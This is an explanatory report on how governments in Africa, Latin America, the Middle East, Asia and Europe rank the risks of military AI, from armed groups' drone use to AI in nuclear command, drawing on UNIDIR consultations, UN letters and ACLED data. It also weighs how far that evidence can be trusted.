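# How States in Different Regions Rank the Risks of Military AI, from Armed Groups to Nuclear Command and Control

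## What does it mean for a state to rank the risks of military AI?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence to weapons. Governments in every part of the world see dangers in it, and they name much the same ones. They disagree about which matter most. Afina, in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), sorted the dangers that governments raised at five regional meetings in 2025 into nine groups:

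- operational and security risks, including threats to troops
- nuclear risks, escalation and stability
- opaque or faulty AI systems
- societal, ethical and environmental harm
- the spread of AI to armed groups outside state control
- threats to critical infrastructure
- breaches of international law
- limited national capacity to manage the technology
- cyberattacks, data problems and disinformation

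A risk ranking is the order in which a state places the dangers of military AI. This order affects the state's laws, its spending and what it asks for in negotiations. States in different regions raised many of the same risks but gave them different weight. Many African states emphasized armed groups, while several states in West Asia and the Middle East were most troubled by the link between AI and nuclear weapons.

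### What armed forces do with AI

Much military AI does not operate weapons directly. A large category is decision-support software, which analyses data and gives commanders assessments or recommendations, including on targets. The US military's main decision-support system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines intelligence from many sources so that staff can find and choose targets faster. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that the system's users had roughly doubled since January, to over 100,000. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Decision-support software can also compare plans. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) describes a division of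 labour in which officers set the area, the time and how much civilian harm is acceptable, and an algorithm simulates the options within those limits.

In Ukraine, AI steers the weapon itself. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes drones that lock on to a target and fly the last few hundred metres on their own, at which point jamming no longer works. AI also guides longer-range weapons such as the Hornet, which can fly more than 200 km. It is a loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead and destroys itself on its target. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, that Ukraine had sent over 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months, most with AI guidance and targeting.

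Militaries also use AI far from the front. *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024) reports that some African navies use it to search surveillance data for signs of pirates and to track organised crime across borders. Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026).

### The summits, the institute and two kinds of danger

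Much of the evidence on how states rank these risks comes from preparations for REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), a series of summits that end in non-binding documents. The summits were held in The Hague in February 2023, Seoul in September 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Support for these documents has slipped. More than 50 states endorsed the first and more than 60 the second, according to RSIS (2026), the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore. At A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not sign, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later listed 45 endorsements of the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

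The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous, voluntarily funded institute in Geneva, reported on the ten regional consultations held before the second and third summits. Afina, one of its researchers, attended all of them. In 2026 UNIDIR opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which it describes as a "global, permanent platform" for work on governing AI in this field (UNIDIR, 2026). The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have all helped fund the centre, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

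A non-state armed group is an organised armed body outside state control, such as an insurgent or jihadist movement. Criminal gangs and cartels have different aims and a different legal status, though governments often mention them together with armed groups. Armed groups can get hold of AI because so much of it is dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. An insurgent can use a commercial drone or a freely available model, for example. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, told reporters in October 2026 that armed groups already use AI to plan and carry out operations and for logistics.

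Nuclear command and control (NC3 in the specialist literature, for nuclear command, control and communications) comprises the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a government manages its nuclear weapons and orders or prevents their use. One worry, raised by speakers at a late 2026 forum on banning nuclear weapons, is that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to weigh their options and defuse a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

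### Six ways in which assessments diverge

Afina's 2024 report lists six ways states differ when they assess the same danger: its likelihood, its potential impact, the key actors, the type of harm in the local context, the order of consequences, and the time frame.

The most familiar way to rank risks is by likelihood. A government fighting insurgents who already fly drones will think an AI-guided drone attack probable, while a government with no insurgency can treat it as remote. States can also rank risks by impact. Two states might assign the same probability to a false alarm leading to nuclear war between two others, but the one that borders the belligerents has far more to lose.

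The question of actors is about who has the technology. It may be rebels who convert a civilian drone, but Afina points out that lawful users can misuse AI too. Measures that keep the technology away from rebels will do little to reassure a state that mainly fears an army or a police force.

The amount and type of harm a system does can depend on where it operates. Persi Paoli and colleagues give the example of an intelligence system whose training data do not cover cultures where carrying arms is acceptable. In such a culture, the system may flag ordinary people as threats. The same flaw might never be noticed where hardly anyone carries a gun.

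Afina uses "order of consequences" to distinguish direct effects from knock-on effects. If an armed group acquires AI-enabled weapons, the direct effect is the deaths it causes with them. The attacks may then disrupt trade and weaken the economy, leaving the state with less to spend on, among other things, supervising its own use of AI. A ministry that counts only casualties will rate the risk lower than one that also considers these later effects.

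Finally, risks differ in time frame. Hackers for hire already use generative AI to write malware. AI in nuclear decision-making may be a later problem, since several nuclear-armed states have declared that they have no plans for it. A government that doubts those declarations, or doubts that they will last, may see the risk as closer.

### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these differences lead to different rankings. Suppose that two states face the same two dangers over the next ten years. One danger is a series of AI-enabled attacks by armed groups, which has a probability of 0.8 and would kill 1,000 people in each state. The other is the use of nuclear weapons by two other countries after an AI-related failure, which has a probability of 0.001. The first state is next to those countries and would lose 5,000,000 people. The second is far away and would lose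 200,000, for example through failed harvests and the collapse of trade. Multiplying probability by deaths gives the expected deaths, a standard way to compare rare disasters with common ones.

| Danger over ten years | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed groups, either state | 0.8 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Nuclear use, neighbouring state | 0.001 | 5,000,000 | 5,000 |
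| Nuclear use, distant state | 0.001 | 200,000 | 200 |

The neighbour ranks the nuclear danger first, at 5,000 against 800 for armed groups, while the distant state ranks armed groups first, at 800 against 200 for the nuclear danger. Neither has made a mistake, and they agree on every fact in the table, including what would happen to the other state.

The rankings also depend on how much weight a state gives to foreign deaths. If the distant state counts deaths in the neighbouring state as much as its own, its nuclear figure rises to 5,200 and its figure for armed groups to 1,600, so nuclear risk ranks first. The same order holds whenever it gives a foreign death more than one seventh of the weight of a death at home. A state far from any nuclear power can therefore rank nuclear risk first out of moderate concern for other people, even if it does not believe that it is in special danger itself.

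The neighbour's order can also flip if its planners look only two years ahead and believe that most of the nuclear danger lies in later years, perhaps because armed forces will bring AI into their nuclear systems only gradually. If the probability of the armed groups' attacks in those two years is 0.3 and the probability of nuclear use is 0.00005, the expected deaths are 300 and 250, and armed groups come first. If the nuclear danger were instead spread evenly over the decade, its two-year probability would be about 0.0002, which makes 1,000 expected deaths, and it would still rank well above armed groups. Governments that argue about "urgency" may therefore be disagreeing about timing, even when they agree on the ten-year total.

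### What the arithmetic leaves out

Nobody knows the real probabilities. For some uses of AI there is a record of events to count, but there is no record of nuclear wars that AI helped to start. Persi Paoli and colleagues concede that any detailed discussion of AI's effect on nuclear command and control is to a degree speculative, because the systems are complex and secret. Afina wrote in 2024 that AI's impact on conflict in general "remains very much speculative". This is deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on the odds or even on how to estimate them. In the example, the neighbour's ranking changes if the ten-year probability of nuclear use falls below 0.00016, and the distant state's changes if it rises above 0.004. If honest experts gave estimates anywhere between 0.0001 and 0.01, either state could defend either order. Each state's ranking would then probably depend on something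 other than evidence about AI, such as its history or how cautious it is about catastrophes.

Ranking risks by expected deaths also doesn't account for rights that a state refuses to trade off. Afina cites a comment on the right to life by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a major human rights treaty. In the committee's view, states should not develop or deploy autonomous weapons, in war or in peace, unless they have established that using them conforms with that right. Saving lives elsewhere does not make up for failing this condition. The table would also leave out some harms that matter a great deal to governments, such as surveillance software that singles out an ethnic minority, which may kill nobody and so would score zero.

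A state may name or leave out a risk for diplomatic reasons, so saying little about a risk does not mean it considers the risk small. At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Dawn: they want responsible limits on military AI but do not want to hold themselves back while their adversaries press on. Such governments have a motive to play down any danger whose remedy would restrict their own forces. States can also hesitate to discuss a risk on principle. Afina reports that participants from Latin America and the Caribbean told the 2025 consultations that talks on AI and nuclear weapons were sensitive because the region has long advocated banning the weapons. One plausible reason is that discussing how to use AI safely in a nuclear arsenal can seem to accept the arsenal.

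### What counts as military

A state has to decide which risks to include before it can rank them, and states start from different places because their armed forces do different jobs. "AI in the military domain" therefore covers different activities in different countries. Some armed forces exist almost entirely to fight wars, while police and other agencies handle security at home. Others guard borders, fight organised crime, carry medical supplies to remote areas or run disaster relief. In Latin America and the Caribbean, there are no wars between states, and Costa Rica has no army. Participants from the region described armed forces that work mainly on national resilience in peacetime and build infrastructure such as airports.

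Persi Paoli and colleagues propose to sort the possibilities by type of operation:

- armed conflict, whether between states or within one
- other operations that require force, such as those against pirates, terrorists, insurgents or organised crime
- support for national security, including help to the police, border security and the protection of critical infrastructure
- assistance, such as peacekeeping, disaster relief, evacuation, and search and rescue

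A campaign against a cartel can become an armed conflict in the legal sense if the violence grows intense enough. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, then applies. International human rights law, which protects individuals against abuse by states, applies in both peace and armed conflict, and Afina notes that it generally gives people more protection.

Participants in 2025 asked whether the discussion should cover an army's use of ordinary cloud services or AI-powered office software, or trade that helps pay for military technology. Some suggested classifying an activity by what it does rather than by its label, as the International Criminal Court does in some of its case law. Afina left the question open and gave the term the widest possible scope.

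The choice of scope can change a ranking even when the underlying dangers stay the same. The distant state described earlier faces 800 expected deaths from armed groups and 200 from nuclear use. If criminal gangs would cause 700 of those 800 deaths, the ranking can depend on who fights the gangs. If the army does, the deaths they cause are counted and armed groups rank first. If the police do, and the government counts only what its army deals with, armed groups account for just 100 deaths and nuclear use ranks first. Differences in scope also complicate comparison between regions. In both 2024 and 2025, the organisers widened the Latin American and Caribbean consultation to include law enforcement, border security and transnational organised crime, which they did not formally do elsewhere, so crime was on that region's agenda from the start.

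## How do we know what governments think, and how far can the evidence be trusted?

Governments have taken part in the consultations of 2024 and 2025, sent written views to the UN, published national strategies and voted on resolutions. Officials did not score a common list of dangers in any of these. A regional ranking is therefore an interpretation of what they chose to raise, and it depends on who attended the consultations and what the organisers asked.

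### The ten meetings

The Netherlands and South Korea organised both rounds, and Spain joined them for the second. Singapore, Türkiye, Kenya, Chile and Costa Rica co-hosted meetings in 2024, and France, Pakistan and Kenya did so in 2025.

| Region | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (Asia-Pacific in 2025) | Singapore, 27 February | Seoul, 20–21 May |
| Middle East and neighbours | Istanbul, 23 May | Islamabad, 17–18 June |
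| Europe and North America | Online, 30 May | Geneva and online, 5 June |
| Africa | Nairobi, 6 June | Nairobi, 27–28 August |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Santiago, 14 June | New York and online, 8–9 December |

According to Afina, six questions guided the 2024 meetings. They covered each region's most important challenges, what helps or hinders cooperation, how international humanitarian law applies, what states were already doing, which subjects international talks should put first, and what should happen next. Two of these questions concern priorities, but neither asks delegates to rank dangers. A delegate could answer the one about challenges by saying that their country has too few engineers.

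Before every 2024 meeting except the online one, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, ran a one-day forecasting exercise. Participants considered situations such as buying surveillance AI from abroad, making military decisions under tension and time pressure, and training police software on public databases and synthetic data. The exercise gave delegates something concrete to discuss, but it may also have influenced which risks they raised. People who have just considered rushed military decisions are probably more likely to bring up escalation. Europeans and North Americans had no such exercise, so delegates from different regions were not equally prepared.

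At the 2025 meetings, delegates discussed national policies, looked back at the first two summits and looked ahead to the third. Risks came up alongside opportunities in the discussion of national policies. Afina describes this discussion as a chance to reinforce, complement and adapt what states had said in 2024, when they discussed risks in depth. A delegation might therefore have said little in 2025 about a danger it had described at length the year before.

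### From thirteen headings to nine

Afina sorted the risks from 2024 under thirteen headings and those from 2025 under nine. Afina does not match the two lists, so the table pairs the headings roughly.

| 2025 category | Closest 2024 headings |
|---|---|
| Operational and security risks | Conflict and security dynamics; overdependency and technical illiteracy |
| Nuclear risks, escalation and stability | Escalation |
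| Opaque or faulty AI systems | Characteristics of AI technologies; interoperability and integration |
| Societal, ethical and environmental harm | Economic and social implications |
| Spread to armed groups | Accessibility; misuse |
| Critical infrastructure | None (part of cyber risks) |
| Breaches of international law | Compliance with international law and ethics |
| Limited national capacity | Structural risks |
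| Cyberattacks, data problems and disinformation | Cyber risks; disruptions to the information environment; availability of reliable data |

Afina's 2024 list of risks had no separate heading for armed groups or nuclear weapons. Afina mentioned armed groups under several headings, including misuse, and discussed nuclear command in separate passages on how priorities differ. A year later, each had its own category. Governments may have become more worried about them, or Afina may have sorted the same worries more neatly. The headings in both lists are in no particular order. The 2024 list also covers risks that "states and experts" discussed, so some items may have come from researchers rather than governments.

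Afina's writing about particular regions is more useful for comparing rankings, though there is little of it. In the table below, "strategic stability" means that nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to build up arms for fear of a first strike.

| Region | Emphasis in 2024 | Emphasis in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Divided on AI in nuclear command: a priority for some, less relevant to others | Spread of AI to armed groups |
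| Asia (Asia-Pacific in 2025) | Divided between misuse, harm to civilians and strategic stability | None singled out |
| Europe and North America | None singled out | None singled out |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Armed groups and organised crime; human rights | Keeping international talks focused mainly on risks |
| Middle East and neighbours | Holding armed groups to account | AI and nuclear weapons |

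The common claim that African and Latin American states stress armed and criminal groups combines evidence from different years. The clearest statement for Africa comes from 2025. African states had also raised armed groups in 2024, but so had states at every other meeting, and when Afina compared priorities that year, the split over nuclear command stood out in Africa. The clearest statement for Latin America and the Caribbean comes from 2024, at a meeting whose agenda already included organised crime. In 2025 Afina noted instead that several of the region's states objected to listing greater lethality among the "opportunities" of responsible AI. None of this contradicts the claim, but neither region's emphasis is equally clear in both rounds.

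The gaps for Europe and North America are also a problem because governments there include some of the heaviest users of military AI. Afina records their views on regulation and industry in some detail but does not say which danger they put first. They surely have priorities, but comparing these with other regions' priorities requires other sources.

### Did the Middle East change its mind?

The biggest apparent change between the rounds is in the Middle East. States at the Istanbul meeting were particularly concerned about how to hold armed groups liable under international law. A year later in Islamabad, some states expressed deep concern about AI and nuclear weapons.

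But the two meetings covered different groups of states. The one in Istanbul covered South East Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia. The one in Islamabad covered West Asia and the Middle East, and its co-host, Pakistan, has nuclear weapons. The groups may have overlapped beyond the Middle East, since participants in 2025 cited the national AI strategies of Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan, among others. Afina does not list the states present at either meeting, so readers cannot check how far the groups overlapped.

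A change of participants alone can produce a shift like this. Suppose that in both years five governments rank nuclear risk first and ten rank armed groups first. If all fifteen attend the first meeting, armed groups lead by ten to five. If the second meeting draws all five governments that rank nuclear risk first but only three of the other ten, nuclear risk leads by five to three, although no government has changed its ranking. It is safest to conclude only that nuclear risk was prominent among the states that met in Islamabad, and we don't know whether it had become more prominent in the Middle East.

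### Unnamed states and a single author

Afina writes of "some states", "a number of states" and "many states", and names none of them when describing how they rank risks. The 2024 report does name countries in other contexts, for example when it places Brazil, Chile and Mexico among the states that favour an approach built on legal requirements and technical solutions. Officials can be franker when nobody will quote them, but without names nobody can check a claim against a particular government's record or follow that government from one year to the next. When Afina reports that some Asian states prioritise misuse, others humanitarian harm and others strategic stability, readers cannot tell whether the three groups are equal in size or one is four times as large as another.

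The same person wrote both reports and heard all ten discussions, so differences between regions are less likely to come from different note-takers. Colleagues and outside reviewers read the drafts. But Afina doesn't mention a second researcher sorting the same statements independently, which is the usual way to test how much a classification depends on who does it. South Korea and Spain, which helped to convene the 2025 meetings and had an interest in agreement at the summit, also paid for the study. Afina argues in the 2024 report that differences between states are not inherently harmful and are sometimes desirable. That may be right, but sharp disagreements may sound milder in the summaries than they did in the meetings.

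Attendance was by invitation. *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025) describes the 2024 participants as policymakers, lawyers and technical experts, some of them from the armed forces. A general and a diplomat from the same country may well put different dangers first. Afina's 2024 report mentions "diverging, or even competing, approaches across ministries", so what looks like a state's ranking could be one ministry's. Participants in the 2025 Asia-Pacific consultation said that the Pacific Islands remained underrepresented.

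The 2025 report needs particular care because one chapter records what states said about risks and policies, while another draws on sessions with companies, universities, civil society and regional organisations. These sessions included one-day round tables after the meetings in Seoul, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. UNIDIR held the round tables for these other groups, though officials could attend.

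Which chapter a claim comes from matters most for nuclear weapons. The chapter on states contains the finding about West Asia and the Middle East, and a warning that AI could speed up a conventional conflict in South Asia until it turned nuclear. The other chapter contains the pages devoted to nuclear command, including the argument that recent escalation in South Asia, accelerated partly by AI, had already demonstrated this danger, and the warning that hackers could corrupt a system's data before anyone switches it on. The points in this second chapter may be correct, and some officials may share them, but they are not evidence of how governments rank risks.

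### What participants voted on in 2025

The only regional numbers from the consultations come from a tabletop exercise, a role-playing game about a fictional conflict. Participants played officials who had two months to buy three AI systems:

- electronic warfare equipment to disrupt an enemy's radio, infrared and radar signals
- a swarm of stealthy uncrewed vehicles to track smuggling by the enemy (boats in the Asia-Pacific version, aircraft elsewhere)
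- a decision-support system to help commanders, including with decisions to use force

For each system, participants chose three out of ten safeguards that UNIDIR had drawn up in advance. The options included regular legal reviews, audits by an independent third party, access to training data and test results, and a complete handover of maintenance from the supplier to the buyer. Because attendance varied, Afina converted the votes into shares, dividing the votes for each safeguard by all the votes that the region cast for that system. These are some of the results for electronic warfare, in per cent:

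| Safeguard | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and the Caribbean | West Asia and Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular legal reviews | 13.3 | 14.7 | 23.3 | 12.5 | 3.0 |
| Independent third-party review | 2.2 | 0 | 13.3 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| Full control of maintenance | 17.0 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 13.6 |

Participants from West Asia and the Middle East wanted to maintain the equipment themselves and had little interest in outside auditors, while Europeans and North Americans tended to prefer the opposite. Some participants in Islamabad explained that government agencies do much of the region's research and development, and that they wanted to keep the state in charge and prevent outside interference.

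The shares don't show how few people voted. Every figure in the Latin American and Caribbean column for electronic warfare is a multiple of 1/24 (12.5% is 3/24, for example), which suggests 24 votes, or eight people with three votes each. The same reasoning gives about ten voters for Europe and North America, 22 for West Asia and the Middle East, 32 for the Asia-Pacific and 45 for Africa. The European and North American figure of 13.3% for third-party review is therefore just four votes, and it could have been half as large if two people had chosen differently. The published data also contain an error, because the European and North American shares for the decision-support system add up to only 93.4%, too far below 100% for rounding to explain.

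Some of the regional contrasts also disappear when the vote is about a different system. For the decision-support system, regular legal reviews received between 16% and 19% of the vote in all five regions, including West Asia and the Middle East, where they had received only 3% for electronic warfare. Participants there wanted legal review more for software that helps decide whom to attack than for equipment that jams signals, so they evidently had no general objection to it.

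Above all, the exercise asked which assurances a buyer would want from a supplier, not how participants rank risks. None of the ten options was about armed groups or nuclear weapons, so the votes cannot show how much participants feared either. A vote for control of maintenance could express fear of sabotage, distrust of foreign companies or a wish to build up local industry. Votes did not have to be realistic either, and most of those who wanted to take over maintenance said they lacked the people and skills to do it. Outside experts also voted alongside officials. Afina describes the results as "indicative" and warns against treating them as regional positions.

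### The letters to the Secretary-General

The written views sent to the UN are attributed by name. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the opportunities and challenges for international peace and security. The UN's disarmament office wrote to every member and observer state on 12 February 2025. The replies that arrived by 11 April are in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025).

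Thirty-one states and the European Union replied in time, so about five out of six UN members did not. By UN regional group, the states divide as follows:

- Western European and other states: 13
- Asia-Pacific: 8
- Latin America and the Caribbean: 5
- Eastern Europe: 4
- Africa: 1 (Egypt)

Seven of the nine states with nuclear weapons replied: Britain, China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. The United States and North Korea did not. The letters are a good source on how nuclear powers describe the dangers, but they are nearly useless for checking whether African governments put armed groups first, because no state in sub-Saharan Africa met the deadline. The UN groups also differ from the regions used in the consultations. Egypt, Israel and Iran could all count as Middle Eastern, but the UN puts Egypt in the African group, Israel in the Western group and Iran in the Asia-Pacific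 group.

Not replying to the Secretary-General is weak evidence that a state lacks interest. Writing a national position takes specialists and agreement between ministries, and Afina's 2024 report suggests that in most armed forces the staff who deal with AI also cover other technologies. Attending a meeting is easier, and *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that 96 states attended UN consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025, about three times as many as had replied to the Secretary-General. The comparison is only a rough guide because the consultations and the replies covered different subjects.

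The wording of the request shaped the answers. It asked governments to concentrate on matters other than lethal autonomous weapons, which may be the main worry of a state concerned about machines killing civilians. It also asked about international peace and security, and a government fighting gangs at home might not see gangs as part of that subject.

The Secretary-General's summary of the letters does not rank the risks. It uses the same phrase, "several States", for those concerned about AI spreading to non-state actors and for those that see a need for human control over nuclear weapons. A reader who wants a ranking has to code the letters, for example by which dangers each government mentions, which it mentions first and how much space it gives to each. Each of these measures can mislead. Pakistan's letter fills about five pages of the UN document and India's about one, so a word count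 would make Pakistan look more worried about almost everything. Adding up mentions across all the letters would mostly measure European opinion, while weighting each region equally would treat Egypt's views as those of all Africa.

The letters are not fully independent of the consultations either. UNIDIR published a briefing note to help states prepare their replies, so similar phrases in two letters may come from the note. UNIDIR also gave the UN its own views, in which Persi Paoli and colleagues write that regions face different threats and perceive risks differently. Their source for this is Afina's 2024 report, so the two documents are not separate evidence for the claim.

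### Other meetings, strategies and votes

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) held three events of its own on military AI in 2025. According to UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025*, 205 and 187 people attended two public webinars in March, about half of them from member states, and 33 delegates met in person in July. The July meeting followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not say who said it. Participants in the series raised use by non-state actors, loss of time for decisions and miscalculation in nuclear command, much as they had in the consultations. This helps to confirm that the list of dangers is widely shared, but not how regions rank them, because UNODA did not link any view to a state or region.

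The forum also affects which dangers states discuss. The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva and deal mostly with international humanitarian law. Bruun and colleagues report that many states welcomed the May 2025 consultations in New York as a chance to discuss human rights outside armed conflict and the spread of these weapons to non-state actors. A researcher who read only the Geneva records might underestimate how much governments care about armed groups.

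National strategies are in some ways better evidence than speeches, because a government has approved the text and may have to fund what it promises. According to a separate United Nations report, more and more states have strategies that cover military and other security uses of AI. But several of those that participants cited in 2025 are general AI strategies that only might apply to the armed forces, and a government is unlikely to publish a candid account of its own weaknesses. In Africa, the strategies are also partly a product of the consultations they might otherwise help to check. Many emerged in 2024 and 2025, which participants in Nairobi saw as a sign that the first round of consultations had raised awareness. If officials learned about a danger at a regional meeting and then wrote it into a strategy, the strategy does not independently confirm what they said there.

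General Assembly votes cover the most states, since every member can take part, and a recorded vote shows each state's choice. In December 2025 the Assembly voted on resolution 80/23, about the risks of AI in nuclear command. But a government votes on a whole text, and it may be responding to a single paragraph, to the sponsors or to an ally's request. Each vote also concerns one danger, so a government can support a resolution on nuclear command and still consider insurgents with drones the more pressing problem. Signatures on the summit documents are also hard to interpret. Afina found that some states had held back because they had no national policy on military AI yet, and that many of those that did not endorse the 2024 document kept coming to the consultations.

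## Why do many African and Latin American states put armed and criminal groups first?

Most governments in Africa and Latin America are more likely to fight insurgents or criminals than a foreign army, so they tend to ask first how AI will help those opponents. Afina reports that participants at the 2025 consultations feared that armed groups, gangs and organised criminals with AI could undermine state authority, disrupt military operations and destabilise whole regions. Some participants, from several regions, thought that wars involving armed groups threatened their security more than wars between states did.

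The danger depends partly on how much AI these groups already have. Armed groups in West Africa have adopted drones very quickly, but drones can drop bombs without AI, and the public evidence is much better for the groups' use of drones than for their use of AI.

### How AI reaches armed and criminal groups

Buying a commercial drone is probably the easiest way for an armed or criminal group to get AI. Many models have software that keeps them steady, follows a planned route or holds a moving object in view. Farmers, film crews and insurgents can all use the same model, so sellers have little chance of knowing where a drone will end up. According to Afina, the forms of misuse discussed at the 2024 consultations included the conversion of uncrewed vehicles. Larger drones are also widely sold. Türkiye, Iran and China export models with increasingly autonomous functions, and these have appeared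 in several armed conflicts.

Software can be even easier to obtain. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and run a copy, and the developer cannot take the copies back. A group that relies on a company's chatbot is easier to stop, because the company can close the group's account. Austria wrote in its letter to the United Nations that language models let people without much programming skill create malware. It also wrote that the models could help people make weapons, for example by providing blueprints or helping them print parts for small arms.

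A group with no technical staff can also hire people who have the skills. A gang can buy a batch of fraudulent messages or a fake video without knowing anything about the AI that produced it. This trade is hard to detect because a government that watches for purchases of AI systems will not notice a customer who buys only the results.

Finally, groups can get equipment from the state itself, since soldiers sometimes sell weapons and insurgents seize them when they overrun a base. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) describes a pattern of coordinated jihadist assaults on military bases across the region. As armies buy more equipment with AI in it, raiders will probably capture more of it. A captured AI system may be less useful than a captured rifle, though, because it can depend on passwords, updates and trained operators. A foreign government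 sponsoring the group could provide all of these, and experts at the 2025 round tables noted that proxy wars are common in some regions.

According to the Secretary-General's summary of the letters to the United Nations, there is no multilateral framework to control the spread of weapons that incorporate AI. Some rules, such as national export laws, cover parts of the trade, but they differ from country to country.

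### Drone attacks in the Sahel

Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), an al-Qaeda affiliate, is fighting the governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Its drone attacks increased at least eightfold in a year, according to Héni Nsaibia, West Africa analyst at ACLED, which records political violence around the world. He gave the ACLED figures in The Guardian's *Côte d’Ivoire wary of jihadist threat in north 10 years on* (2026). Other ACLED counts have appeared in The Guardian and in Channel Africa's *Jihadist groups expand drone warfare across West Africa*.

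| What ACLED counted | Period | Number | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drone strikes by JNIM | 2024 | Fewer than 10 | The Guardian, May 2026 |
| Armed drone strikes by JNIM | 2025 | About 80 | The Guardian, May 2026 |
| Cases of drone violence by JNIM across the Sahel | Three years to March 2026 | More than 100 | The Guardian, March 2026 |
| Drone strikes by JNIM in Burkina Faso and Mali | From 2023 | At least 69 | Channel Africa |
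| Drone incidents involving Islamic State West Africa Province | From 2014 | 16, of which 10 were attacks | The Guardian, March 2026 |
| Drone attacks by two Islamic State affiliates, mostly in Nigeria | Not given | About 20 | Channel Africa |

The counts do not match exactly because they cover different periods, countries and kinds of event. The figure of 69, for example, leaves out Niger and probably dates from before the end of 2025. But the counts all show that JNIM uses drones far more than the Islamic State affiliates do, and that most of its drone attacks are recent.

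The Islamic State affiliates may be catching up in using drones. On 29 January 2026, Islamic State Sahel Province attacked the international airport and military airbase in Niamey, Niger's capital. Reports differ on whether the attackers used mortars and rocket-propelled grenades or delivered explosives by drone. If they used drones, it was the group's first drone attack in Niger, according to *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack is the first-ever* (Serwat, 2026).

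Criminal groups in Mexico and armed groups in Colombia have also attacked with drones, many of them commercial models carrying improvised explosives. As in the Sahel, a person can fly these drones by radio control, without any AI.

### How much of this is AI?

A person steers a remotely piloted drone by radio, but an AI-guided drone can finish its attack without a pilot, as some Ukrainian drones do. ACLED's published counts don't separate the two types, so JNIM's 80 strikes show that the group has learned to use drones on a large scale, but not that it has AI-guided ones.

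It would be hard to tell from attack reports alone whether a person or a program steered a drone in its last seconds. Investigators would usually need to recover the drone or its data. After the Niamey attack, accounts differed even on whether any drones were involved.

Government participants at the 2025 consultations reported that armed groups, criminals and gangs were using AI for logistics and financing, to support combat, to spread disinformation and to harm national agencies. Afina gives no dates, places or numbers of cases for these uses, so readers cannot tell how many groups were involved. In 2024, Latin American and Caribbean participants had already reported that cyberattacks by criminal organisations and armed groups were becoming more sophisticated. Some states in the region were using AI in their defences because they had too few specialists.

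Other dangers were still mostly expectations. Experts at the 2025 round tables worried about small AI-equipped projectiles that could find and follow targets on their own, and about armed groups getting AI-enhanced tools for cyberattacks and espionage. The public evidence suggests that armed drones are an established danger in the Sahel and that some groups use AI for propaganda and support work, but that armed groups' use of AI-guided weapons is still largely a forecast.

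That forecast is plausible. A group that already has pilots, explosives and a supply of drones needs only better software or a better component to add AI guidance, and JNIM went from a handful of drone strikes to dozens within a year. But one of the main reasons to replace a pilot with AI guidance is to get past jamming, so a group whose opponents have few jammers gains less from it and may not adopt it for some time.

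The number of people these groups kill without AI also matters. ACLED's *Economic warfare escalates as militants expand beyond the Sahel* (2025) reports that political violence killed over 10,000 people in Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger from 1 January to 28 November 2025, including those killed by government forces. If each of JNIM's 80 or so drone strikes had killed ten people, which is probably too high, the strikes would account for less than 8% of these deaths. AI-guided drone strikes would account for an even smaller share, perhaps none.

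A ministry that ranks "armed groups with AI" as its top risk may therefore be concerned mainly about the armed groups. That concern calls for different policies than a concern about AI. If the groups would be almost as dangerous without AI, controls on AI will save few lives, and the government might do more good by spending the money on soldiers, courts or roads.

There is still a good argument for the ranking, because when violence is already this deadly, even a small proportional increase would kill many more people. If AI made the fighting in the three countries 10% deadlier, it would add more than 1,000 deaths over a similar period, compared with five a year in a country that has 50 such deaths annually. African governments can therefore believe that AI will make only a modest difference to insurgents and, without contradiction, rank this danger above others.

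### Africa's wars

In 2024, Afina cited an estimate of over 30 non-international armed conflicts in Africa, meaning wars between a state and an armed group or between such groups. The estimate came from a project at the Geneva Academy, a research institute that classifies conflicts under international law. A state that fights several groups can be in several of these conflicts at once, so the estimate is not a count of countries.

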